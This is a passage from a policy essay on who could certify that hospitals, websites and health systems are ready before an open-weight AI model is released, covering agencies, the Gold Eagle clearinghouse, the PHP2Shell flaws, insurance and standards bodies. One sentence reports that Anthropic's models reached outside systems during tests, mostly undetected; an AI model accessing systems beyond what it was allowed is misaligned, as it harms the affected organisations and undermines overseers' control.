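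In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects instead to the secrecy of the White House's August framework. Outsiders did not know who would evaluate the models, by what criteria, or with what results, so they could not tell an honest approval from a favour to a friendly company. Londoño accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

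A secret test can still find a flaw that the developer then repairs, so Londoño goes too far in saying that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But a certificate is meant to let people rely on a judgment whose evidence they have not seen, so an institute that issued one would have to publish the standard, its methods, the result and the signatory's name. It could withhold the test questions and the names of vulnerable hospitals if a second body with the right clearances checked them.

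### Which part of the judgment an institute could sign

Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation, and apply them in two steps. They first ask who is able to develop one, which depends on expertise, money, access to the model and any need for classified information. They then look among those candidates for one that would be quick and independent enough. If the best-qualified candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could detect a bad evaluation.

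Thurnherr and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model provides detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which requires extensive access to the model. Their criteria favor a government institute for this work, because it may involve classified information and the possible harm is so large. For tests of how much a model helps people with unclassified biology, they would have public bodies fund several outside groups, and possibly require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need no special access. With open weights, more tests would need special access, and an institute that already held the weights would have an advantage.

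The criteria were written for tests of models, but the same questions work for tests of society. To find out how many hospitals have installed a patch, an evaluator needs knowledge of hospital networks and the authority to ask for records, but doesn't need the model. An AI institute has no particular advantage in finding this out, or in finding out how quickly a factory could produce a vaccine.

An institute could therefore sign a statement about capability. It would cover what a well-resourced user could get the model to do after removing the safeguards, how much of that existing models can already do, and how soon another open-weight model is likely to match it. The statement should give the computing budget for each result, as AISI advises, so that readers can see how hard the testers tried. The institute could also help judge which attacks the capability makes possible, if police and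 intelligence agencies supplied evidence about the people who might carry them out.

The institute would have to rely on bodies that can demand the data for findings on who is exposed, which defences exist, how widely they are in place and how fast they respond. Elected officials or a regulator they appoint would have to set the accepted level of harm, and a legislature would have to provide the power to keep the weights private in the meantime.

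AISI could probably produce the capability statement now if a developer gave it the weights early enough. CAISI has some of the same skills, but few people would have reason to rely on its signature until it has a permanent director, a basis in law and a duty to publish its findings.

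## Could cybersecurity and health agencies each certify their own field?

Cybersecurity and health agencies already deal with the hospitals, laboratories and suppliers that an AI evaluation institute knows little about. If each agency could vouch for the defences in its field, a certifier could consider those statements alongside the institute's finding about the model. How much an agency could honestly vouch for depends on what it can see and whom it can order to act.

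### What cybersecurity agencies can see and order

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch by a set date, and monitoring tools on their networks show it much of what they run. The NSA can give similar orders for national security systems, which include classified and many military networks. Both agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses (CPO Magazine).

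An order doesn't guarantee that anyone carries it out. After a suspected intrusion at one civilian agency, CISA found that the agency had been slow to fix vulnerabilities, had not tested its response plan and did not continuously review its security alerts.

Outside the federal government, CISA mostly advises. It scans the internet for vulnerable machines, and hospitals and utilities can ask it to check theirs for free. If it finds a vulnerable machine in critical infrastructure but can't tell who owns it, it can subpoena the internet provider for the owner's name. It can then warn the owner, but it can't make the owner install a patch.

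A 2022 law required CISA to write rules making critical-infrastructure operators report serious attacks within 72 hours. But victims can only report attacks they notice. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests. In two of them, the affected organisations had not detected the access, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026).

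Regulators of particular industries can sometimes do more, but their powers are patchy. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government and industry, helps victims of serious attacks and sends warnings to organisations that sign up for them. It is not a regulator. Other authorities can fine operators of essential services for poor security, and for English hospitals that authority is the health department. Much of what the NCSC and its American counterparts produce is guidance. In July 2026, for example, they joined Dutch and Japanese agencies in issuing advice on disclosing software flaws, as Inside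 Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes.

An agency can also know about a weakness without being able to fix it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and that none had passed. NHS Digital could therefore have truthfully refused a readiness certificate, but it had no power to make the trusts improve.

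### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could give agencies better information about software flaws. In June 2026, the White House ordered the Treasury to set it up with the NSA, CISA and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. Its staff are meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute patches.

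The Treasury houses the clearinghouse (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*), and Carnegie Mellon University is helping to build its software, according to CPO Magazine. In August, CISA launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps staff validate the rest (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

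Gold Eagle has no new power to order repairs. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes it as using the government's "existing authorities and resources". At the end of July, the administration had not explained how companies could join, how it would protect what they submitted or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned that a court might later make participants hand over their vulnerability data, although a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may give them some protection. A hospital supplier with a serious flaw might therefore choose not to join.

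Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Ondrejka, whose company sells planning software to military commands, objects that the clearinghouse has not given defenders access to the most capable AI models.

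A certifier would want to know when someone reported each flaw, when a patch came out and when the affected organisations installed it. Gold Eagle could collect the first two dates in the course of its work. It would depend on organisations to volunteer the third, or on scans of the machines that outsiders can reach.

### When could an agency have declared websites ready?

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. This case helps show what an agency would have needed to know, and by when, to certify that websites were ready for a model that was good at finding such flaws.

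A developer saw the first signs of one flaw in PHP in 2024. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The small security team made decisions by consensus and repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

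The maintainers then prepared patches in secret and gave them to large hosting companies in advance. Attackers made their first known attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Word of the flaws spread online on 20 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The software company Chainguard then released the fix early, which let attackers study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

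Two days after those patches, another serious flaw became public, and the maintainers scheduled its fix for November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November they patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The table takes five dates on which an agency might have signed a certificate.

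| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What the signatory would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Calif had just begun an audit of PHP | A way to take over servers, reported ten days later |
| 16 October | Maintainers were finishing the patches in secret | Attack attempts that began the next day |
| 22 October | Patches were available to everyone | Most servers would still lack them five days later |
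| 24 October | Organisations were installing the patches | A newly public flaw with no fix until November |
| 18 November | Organisations had had four weeks to install them | An October fix was incomplete |

The agency would have needed an inventory of servers to judge how many were protected. Many operators spent 21 October working out whether they used PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). By 27 October, the security company Censys had counted more than 10 million patched PHP services out of 42 million on the internet, or about a quarter. VirusTotal, which counts internet addresses instead, found 5.1 million running PHP. At least 758,000 of these used old versions that the maintainers no longer repair.

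Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. If they are right, waiting longer would not bring websites close to the 95% coverage of the hypothetical hospitals. Website owners would have to replace the old systems, take them offline or put some other protection in front of them.

Private companies saw the attacks before CISA did. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. On 21 October, CISA said it had not observed anyone exploiting them, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026). The next day, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported millions of attempts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*).

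On 26 October CISA gave civilian federal agencies three days to install the patches, but it could only urge everyone else to install them. Greig (2026) noted in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that it was also unclear how many federal systems used PHP. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* that the NSA and FBI had likewise advised organisations to update or go offline.

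The feared wave of website takeovers did not come in October. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits the advance distribution of patches and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. An agency that had declared websites ready on 22 October could have cited the quiet week that followed as proof, even though most servers were still unpatched.

An agency could certify how fast maintainers repair known flaws in their software, but not that the software has no undiscovered ones. PHP's maintainers took 71 days from Calif's report to release patches, and nearly four weeks to fix the flaw that became public on 23 October. If the standard required a patch within 30 days, they would have failed it the first time and passed it the second. However, they work for a small non-profit project that CISA does not control. Since July they had also worked through more than 100 reports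 that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### No health agency holds all the evidence

In the United States and Britain, several organisations hold the evidence that a certifier would need about defences against biological weapons.

| Evidence | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | State and local health departments, which share data with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) in England; separate bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
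| Stockpiles | The federal health department's preparedness office; states and hospitals for their own stocks | UKHSA, on behalf of the health department; the health service for its own stocks |
| Vaccine production | Manufacturers; the Food and Drug Administration inspects factories | Manufacturers; the medicines regulator inspects factories |
| DNA orders | Private suppliers, which federal guidance asks to report suspicious orders to the FBI | Private suppliers, which follow voluntary screening guidance from the technology department |

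CDC has less access to data than people might expect. State laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to state or local officials, but states mostly share these reports with CDC voluntarily. During the COVID-19 emergency, a temporary law required laboratories to send test results to the federal government, but that requirement ended in May 2023. CDC also used to run the national stockpile, but the health department moved it to the preparedness office in 2018.

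UKHSA could sign a broader statement than any American health agency, because it detects outbreaks, manages stocks and oversees the government's partnership with Moderna, which has built a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire. It would still need other bodies to tell it about DNA orders and about outbreaks outside England.

These gaps matter because the separate facts only become useful when someone combines them. Suppose an engineered disease has infected 100 people, the number doubles every five days, and the national stockpile holds 50,000 courses of a treatment. If every patient needs one course and nothing slows the spread, the stockpile will run out after about 45 days. If the manufacturer needs 100 days to deliver more, patients will go without treatment for nearly two months. The official in charge of the stockpile could truthfully certify that it was full, and the manufacturer that its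 factory worked, even though the country was badly unprepared.

Responsibility for fraud is also divided. In the United States, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission collect complaints, while banks and their regulators hold most payment records. British police, banks and financial regulators divide the work similarly. Responsibility for chemical risks is likewise split among environmental, workplace-safety and police authorities. CISA used to inspect security at high-risk American chemical plants, but Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023.

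### Agencies would be grading their own work

If CISA ordered federal agencies to install a patch and then certified that they were protected, it would be judging its own performance. An official might hide a poor result to avoid blame, or emphasise it to get a bigger budget. Because the bias could run in either direction, outsiders could not correct for it by assuming that every agency's report was too optimistic.

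The British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in October 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus. The organisers concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe pandemic, but the government did not publish their report until October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Although the officials who ran the exercise had been candid, the public could not act on their findings before then.

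An agency may also be unaware of its own weaknesses. A CISA contractor put dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public code repository, where they stayed for almost six months until a journalist warned the agency, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026). CISA then published an account of what went wrong, which a security expert quoted in the article praised for its transparency. But admitting an old mistake is easier than announcing a current weakness while a developer is waiting for a decision.

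An organisation can have a budget motive without being dishonest. In the same post about PHP2Shell, the PHP Foundation admitted to a "structural failure" and asked organisations that depend on PHP for more support. Both seem reasonable, but readers have to judge them knowing that the foundation benefits if people think it needs more money.

Inspectors general, who audit US agencies from within and report to both Congress and the agency's head, are one safeguard. Federal law also requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year. An inspector general could check whether CISA's evidence supported its certificate. However, in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the health department. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Inspectors general also have little reach into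 private hospitals, which would supply most of the evidence.

Outside exercises could test the defences more directly. An independent team could pick hospitals at random, choose the simulated attack and send the results to the certifier and the agency at the same time. This would stop the agency from selecting its best hospitals or withholding a bad result, as the British government did with Cygnus. The team would need the hospitals' permission or a law requiring them to take part, and it would have to avoid endangering patients.

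A government could also bar the people who run the stockpile from certifying it. Similarly, FEMA's reviewers assess emergency plans that state officials have written. But few people understand a national stockpile well enough to check it, and many of those who do have worked for the office that runs it.

Outsiders can also check some claims about software by taking their own measurements. If CISA had said in late October that nearly all PHP servers were patched, anyone could have compared the claim with the Censys count. No company can count the doses in a government warehouse over the internet, so health agencies would need stronger formal safeguards than cybersecurity agencies.

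### What if the certifier wants some flaws left open?

A signals intelligence agency has a more serious conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers through unpatched flaws. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for years. Reports say the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that its hacking tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it.

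In 2016, the NSA knew of a flaw in Windows and kept it secret. If someone had asked it to certify that hospitals could withstand attacks on Windows, signing would have hidden the danger, and refusing without an explanation might have led others to look for the flaw. The NCSC could face the same choice because it is part of GCHQ, which is also an intelligence agency.

Both governments have procedures for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. In the United States, a board from several agencies weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against the danger to the public, with the NSA as its secretariat. The government says it disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023, but it hasn't said how many it kept secret. In Britain, GCHQ runs its own process. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee for the hardest cases, and an outside commissioner reviews the system. These procedures make a careless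 decision less likely, but an outsider still can't tell whether a certificate leaves out a flaw that the government is using.

Giving the job to CISA would help, because it has no mission to break into foreign systems. But it would not fully solve the problem, since CISA's parent department sits on the American board that decides which flaws to keep secret, and its officials may know of flaws they cannot mention. A certificate would be more honest if it covered publicly known flaws and how quickly they are fixed, and explicitly excluded flaws the government had kept secret.

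Better AI models also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw in PHP on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported it 13 days later. If several teams can find a flaw within two weeks of each other, an intelligence agency can't count on being the only one that knows about it. Before a capable open-weight model came out, the board would have good reason to reconsider each flaw it had kept secret and ask whether people could find it with the new model.

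### Sharing information with AI institutes

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose that experts in the fields most exposed to misuse lead society's preparations. They suggest that agencies in those fields work with AI institutes and exchange intelligence, so that the agencies learn early what new models can do and the institutes learn which risks to test for.

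A certifier would benefit if agencies and institutes shared information with each other. If CISA told an institute about old software that hospitals could not replace, the institute could test whether a model could break into that software, instead of testing it on an invented company network. If it could, CISA could warn the hospitals before the weights were public. Health agencies could similarly tell an institute which laboratory steps have held attackers back, and learn whether a model makes any of them easier.

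Özcan and colleagues cite as precedents a NATO centre for cyber defence and the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which studies how new technology affects chemical weapons treaties. Both show that specialists can advise governments on new technology. But the chemical weapons board does not declare countries prepared, and neither shows that sharing information leads anyone to act on it.

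Sharing is also risky because each additional person told about an unpatched flaw could leak it, as the PHP maintainers discovered. An agency that helped choose the institute's tests could steer it away from software that the agency had failed to protect, so the institute should choose some targets on its own. Both sides would also need deadlines, since a busy agency with no duty to respond to a warning might leave it unread.

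The potential benefit is still large. Ten weeks before the public patches, Calif and OpenAI had shown how dangerous the PHP problem was. If CISA had received a warning in August, it could have ordered civilian agencies to list every system that used PHP. It could have done this without revealing the flaw, perhaps by asking about several other languages as well. CISA would then have known in October how many federal systems needed the patch.

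## Could insurers certify readiness through what they agree to cover?

Insurers lose money if they wrongly judge hospitals ready, whereas an agency may only be embarrassed. Before selling a policy, an insurer can inspect the buyer, demand improvements, set a price or refuse. If insurers offered hospitals cheap cover against attacks that use a new open-weight model, a certifier could treat the offer as evidence that hospitals were ready.

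Cyber insurance covers a hospital's own costs after an attack, so the premium should depend partly on the hospital's defences. A developer's liability insurance pays if a court holds the developer responsible for someone else's loss. Its premium depends on the developer's chance of losing in court, which may have little to do with whether any hospital has installed a patch.

### How an insurer would price the risk to hospitals

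A simple premium is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, plus a loading, which is an extra charge in case the estimate is wrong. Suppose the country in the hypothetical hospital case has 1,000 hospitals, and each wants a policy that pays $10 million after an outage of more than a day. In the first year there are 126 long outages, so the average hospital has a 12.6% chance of making a claim and an expected loss of $1.26 million. A year later there are two, and the expected loss falls to $20,000. With a $40,000 loading, the premium is then $60,000.

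Cyber insurance premiums are typically between 0.05% and 0.5% of the most a policy will pay, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a seller of AI insurance, calls rates above 10% exorbitant. The hospitals' rate would fall from over 12% to 0.6%, so a certifier watching the market would see cover go from barely obtainable to almost normal.

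This works if the outages are unrelated. The insurer collects $60 million, enough to pay six claims. It would average two claims a year and face more than six in fewer than one year in 200.

But suppose 400 of the hospitals use the same records software, and criminals use the new model to find a flaw in it. If all 400 are out of action for more than a day, the insurer owes $4 billion, or about 67 years of premiums. Selling more policies to hospitals with that software would increase the loss. Even a 1% annual chance of such an attack adds $40 million a year to expected claims, twice the cost of the ordinary outages. The largest part of the price would therefore depend on the insurer's estimate of that chance, which is the estimate it would have the least evidence for.

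Past claims may also mislead insurers about future risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, quotes an analyst at the modelling firm CyberCube who says that ransomware used to require a paid team, which limited how many victims were worth attacking. If a downloaded model can do the team's work, a small hospital with no history of claims may become a target.

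### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have been removing coverage for AI from their policies. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard wording that the Insurance Services Office writes for US insurers. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. Not all of these insurers will use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. W.R. Berkley's filing excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, that wording could exclude claims from an attack in which only the criminal used AI.

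Most insurers have not taken a position on whether to cover AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes how researchers at RAND, a policy institute, read insurers' regulatory filings. The largest group of policies neither covers nor excludes AI losses explicitly, so customers may have to go to court to find out whether they are insured.

A few specialists sell AI cover. Munich Re pays when a customer's AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers losses from AI errors up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC covers up to $50 million. AIUC requires its customers to meet its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and outside testers check their compliance every quarter. These conditions concern the customer's AI system, so meeting them would not show that anyone else could withstand its misuse.

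The largest developers want far more cover than this market supplies. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Cyber insurers already protect themselves against attacks that hit many customers at once. Most of their policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Chubb has offered policies with separate limits for widespread attacks and terms that give customers 45 days to install a patch before they bear a growing share of any loss. Those terms reward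 prompt patching, but 45 days is long compared with how quickly attackers now exploit flaws. Allen cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell to roughly ten hours in 2026.

Exclusions can also be hard to apply. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion because the insurers called the attack an act of war. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024.

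A certifier would have to check what policies cover as well as what they cost. A hospital's premium might be low because its defences are good, or because the policy excludes the attack the certifier is worried about. A refusal to offer cover is also ambiguous, since the insurer may be unable to estimate the risk.

### Has cyber insurance made customers safer?

Insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication common, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) argues that cyber insurers have done little overall to reduce their customers' risk.

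Insurers lacked data because most organisations did not have to report attacks, and criminals kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. They relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security, but these often missed how well a safeguard was set up. Many insurers kept these checks light for fear of losing business to less demanding competitors.

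Premiums therefore depended mostly on a customer's revenue and industry, and companies that improved their security often paid no less. If insurers treat hospitals this way, the price in the hypothetical case would not fall. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder, because there is less agreement about which safeguards work.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about the market. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small market to a $16.6 billion one in the United States. They may be right, but a large market can still do little for safety. Cyber insurance also took about 20 years to mature, while open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed ones within months.

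### Why open weights fit insurance badly

A liability insurer has reason to assess only the harm that its customer may have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on state policy, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the person who misuses it, and a court may hold only that person liable. The victim may not learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

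An insurer could offer cheap cover for a very dangerous release without making any mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a model to cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If courts would hold the developer liable in only one in 20 such cases, and the developer's policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected loss is $25,000 a year.

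Most victims would not be customers of the developer or the insurer, so they could not negotiate better terms or take their business elsewhere. Insurers can also learn little about misuse from the lawsuits they have seen so far. In one database that RAND examined, 60% of generative AI cases concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

The law may change. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the Trump administration has come to favour legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, but it is unclear who would pay. Congress could make developers strictly liable, in which case victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, though they would still have to connect the attack to the model.

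Another difficulty is that many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, usually a year. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the insurer can decline to renew, but people can keep using the weights. An insurer that covers only the first year therefore has no stake in harm the model causes later.

Publishing a model's weights lets insurers download and test it. Gallagher Re found that insurers could not judge the strongest closed models because developers restricted access. But insurers would need access to an open-weight model before its release for their test results to affect the decision to release it.

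Private insurers don't have enough money to cover the worst cases, however well a model is tested. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, while a pandemic can cost trillions. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once harm exceeds what a developer and its insurer can pay, neither has a further financial reason to prevent it. As a remedy, the essay proposes punitive damages, which would let courts charge developers more than the cost of the harm already done.

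### How the United States insures nuclear plants

Insurers were unwilling to cover commercial nuclear plants on their own in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Private insurance paid for the first part of any damage, and the federal government promised to cover more. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the nuclear industry.

The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress would decide whether to provide further compensation. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million.

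The private insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. It has few customers and no competitor for this cover, so it has less reason than a cyber insurer to be lenient with them. An operator can't get a licence without insurance, so the pool could in principle keep a plant closed by refusing to cover it. But the NRC makes its own finding on emergency planning and does not treat the insurance as proof that the public is protected.

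Allen finds the comparison between nuclear power and AI limited. There are only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one federal regulator, and an accident happens in one place. Companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, and a single flaw could cause losses in thousands of them. Open-weight models are even less like reactors, because an insurer can't inspect private computers whose owners it doesn't know. It could inspect the hospitals, but they don't decide whether to release the model.

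### Compulsory cover and government backstops

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators do. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI uses and strict liability for some harms. Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes.

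A developer could not meet Trout's requirement through a captive, an insurance company that it owns, because it would then be judging itself. Private insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6–10% of the limit, but he expects coverage much above $500 million to be unavailable. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to, government could force insurers to share the risk. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and another colleague at AIUC propose a mutual that would also enforce standards and review incidents.

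If developers needed this insurance before they could publish weights, an insurer could block a release almost as a certifier could. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing would still apply. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty, and that an insurer can demand precautions without knowing the exact risk. That is a good argument for using insurance to set safety rules, but a certifier needs to know whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

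The cost would fall hardest on developers that give their models away. At a premium of 6–10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, which a university or start-up could not pay. Trout would let smaller developers buy less cover, but a small developer's model can do as much damage as a large company's once people can download it. A developer in a country without the requirement could publish an equivalent model without buying any cover.

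Other proposals would have government pay for losses too large for the industry. Allen describes one from an AIUC report with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would add tens of billions. Allen suggests putting federal money above both, modelled on Price-Anderson. The other model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses after a major attack. According to the AIUC report, that programme works as a subsidy and has made insurers and their customers less careful.

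Allen also wants the law to define in advance which events would qualify, such as a particular kind of failure in an AI model. A criminal's use of an open-weight model to break into hospitals might not qualify, because the model would be working as its user intended. Government could instead charge developers a premium based on the risk of each release, but calculating it would require the same estimate of harm that a certifier lacks.

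### What an insurer gains by saying yes

An insurer that refuses cover earns no premium. When several insurers compete in a new market, they may charge too little in order to win customers and collect data, as Trout acknowledges. A mutual insurer would face less of this pressure, but its owners would be the developers that wanted to release models.

An insurer can also reduce its losses without reducing harm, by excluding the worst events or helping customers defend lawsuits. In 2023, one estimate put insured US losses from a once-in-250-year cyber catastrophe at $30 billion. Another put the total cost of a severe scenario to the US economy at $1.1 trillion over five years. These estimates describe different events, but they suggest how much of the harm might fall on people other than insurers.

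Personal ties can affect judgment too. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, AIUC's chief executive used to work at Anthropic, and another founder sits on the board of METR, which evaluates AI models. That experience probably helps them assess AI, but it creates the same conflict of interest that an AI institute has when it hires from industry.

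A different kind of policy would align the insurer's interests more closely with the certifier's. The developer could buy cover that paid hospitals a fixed sum whenever more than five had long outages in a year, whoever was to blame. The insurer would then have a direct financial stake in whether the standard in the hypothetical case was met. The cover would be expensive because it would also pay for outages unrelated to the model. The payout would have to be large enough that the insurer would lose a significant amount if it misjudged the risk.

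### What insurers' data could add

Insurers could help a certifier without certifying readiness themselves. A cyber insurer's claims files may show how an attacker got into a hospital's systems, whether the hospital had installed the relevant patch and how long recovery took. A certifier could use these files to test hospitals' preparedness scores. Insurers may also know how many of their customers depend on the same software supplier, which a single hospital cannot see.

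Insurers' files are incomplete. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers hire after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because the information could be used in court. The files also omit uninsured hospitals, which may be the least prepared. A law could require insurers to share anonymous records, and could protect hospitals that gave honest answers, much as Congress protected statements about Year 2000 readiness.

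*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests adapting a yearly exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme to the most severe AI risks. In that exercise, the government gives insurers hypothetical attacks and requires them to estimate their losses from each. Before an open-weight release, a regulator could ask every cyber insurer what it would owe if attackers disabled a widely used hospital system. The answers would show where losses would be concentrated, but not how likely the attack was or how much harm would be uninsured.

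Insurers could help less with biological attacks. Life insurers do model pandemics, so they could help estimate deaths from an outbreak of a given size, but not the chance that an AI model would help someone start one.

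## Could standards bodies and private auditors do it?

Insurers that require customers to meet a standard usually rely on one organisation to write it and another to check compliance. A government could use the same organisations to judge society's readiness. It would first have to decide which of them does what, because "certification" can mean several different jobs.

### Who writes the criteria, and who signs?

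A standards body writes the criteria. An accreditation body checks that assessors are competent and impartial. A certification body, usually a private company, then assesses an organisation or product against the criteria and issues the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped write it but doesn't certify anyone. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an auditing company approved by a US accreditation body.

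The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. If the European Commission accepts one of their standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The standards were due in 2025 but were late. Even with standards in place, most providers of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Outside assessors called notified bodies check some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed an outside check.

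| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | European AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request |
| Approves the assessors | National accreditation bodies | National authorities, often using accreditation bodies |
| Issues the certificate | Private certification bodies | Notified bodies for some systems; other providers declare their own compliance |
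| What the result covers | How an organisation manages AI | A high-risk system and its provider's quality controls |

Neither set of standards covers a country's preparedness. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider how its AI could affect society, but the auditor only checks that it has a sound process for doing so. Anthropic could therefore keep its certificate even if no hospital had patched its software.

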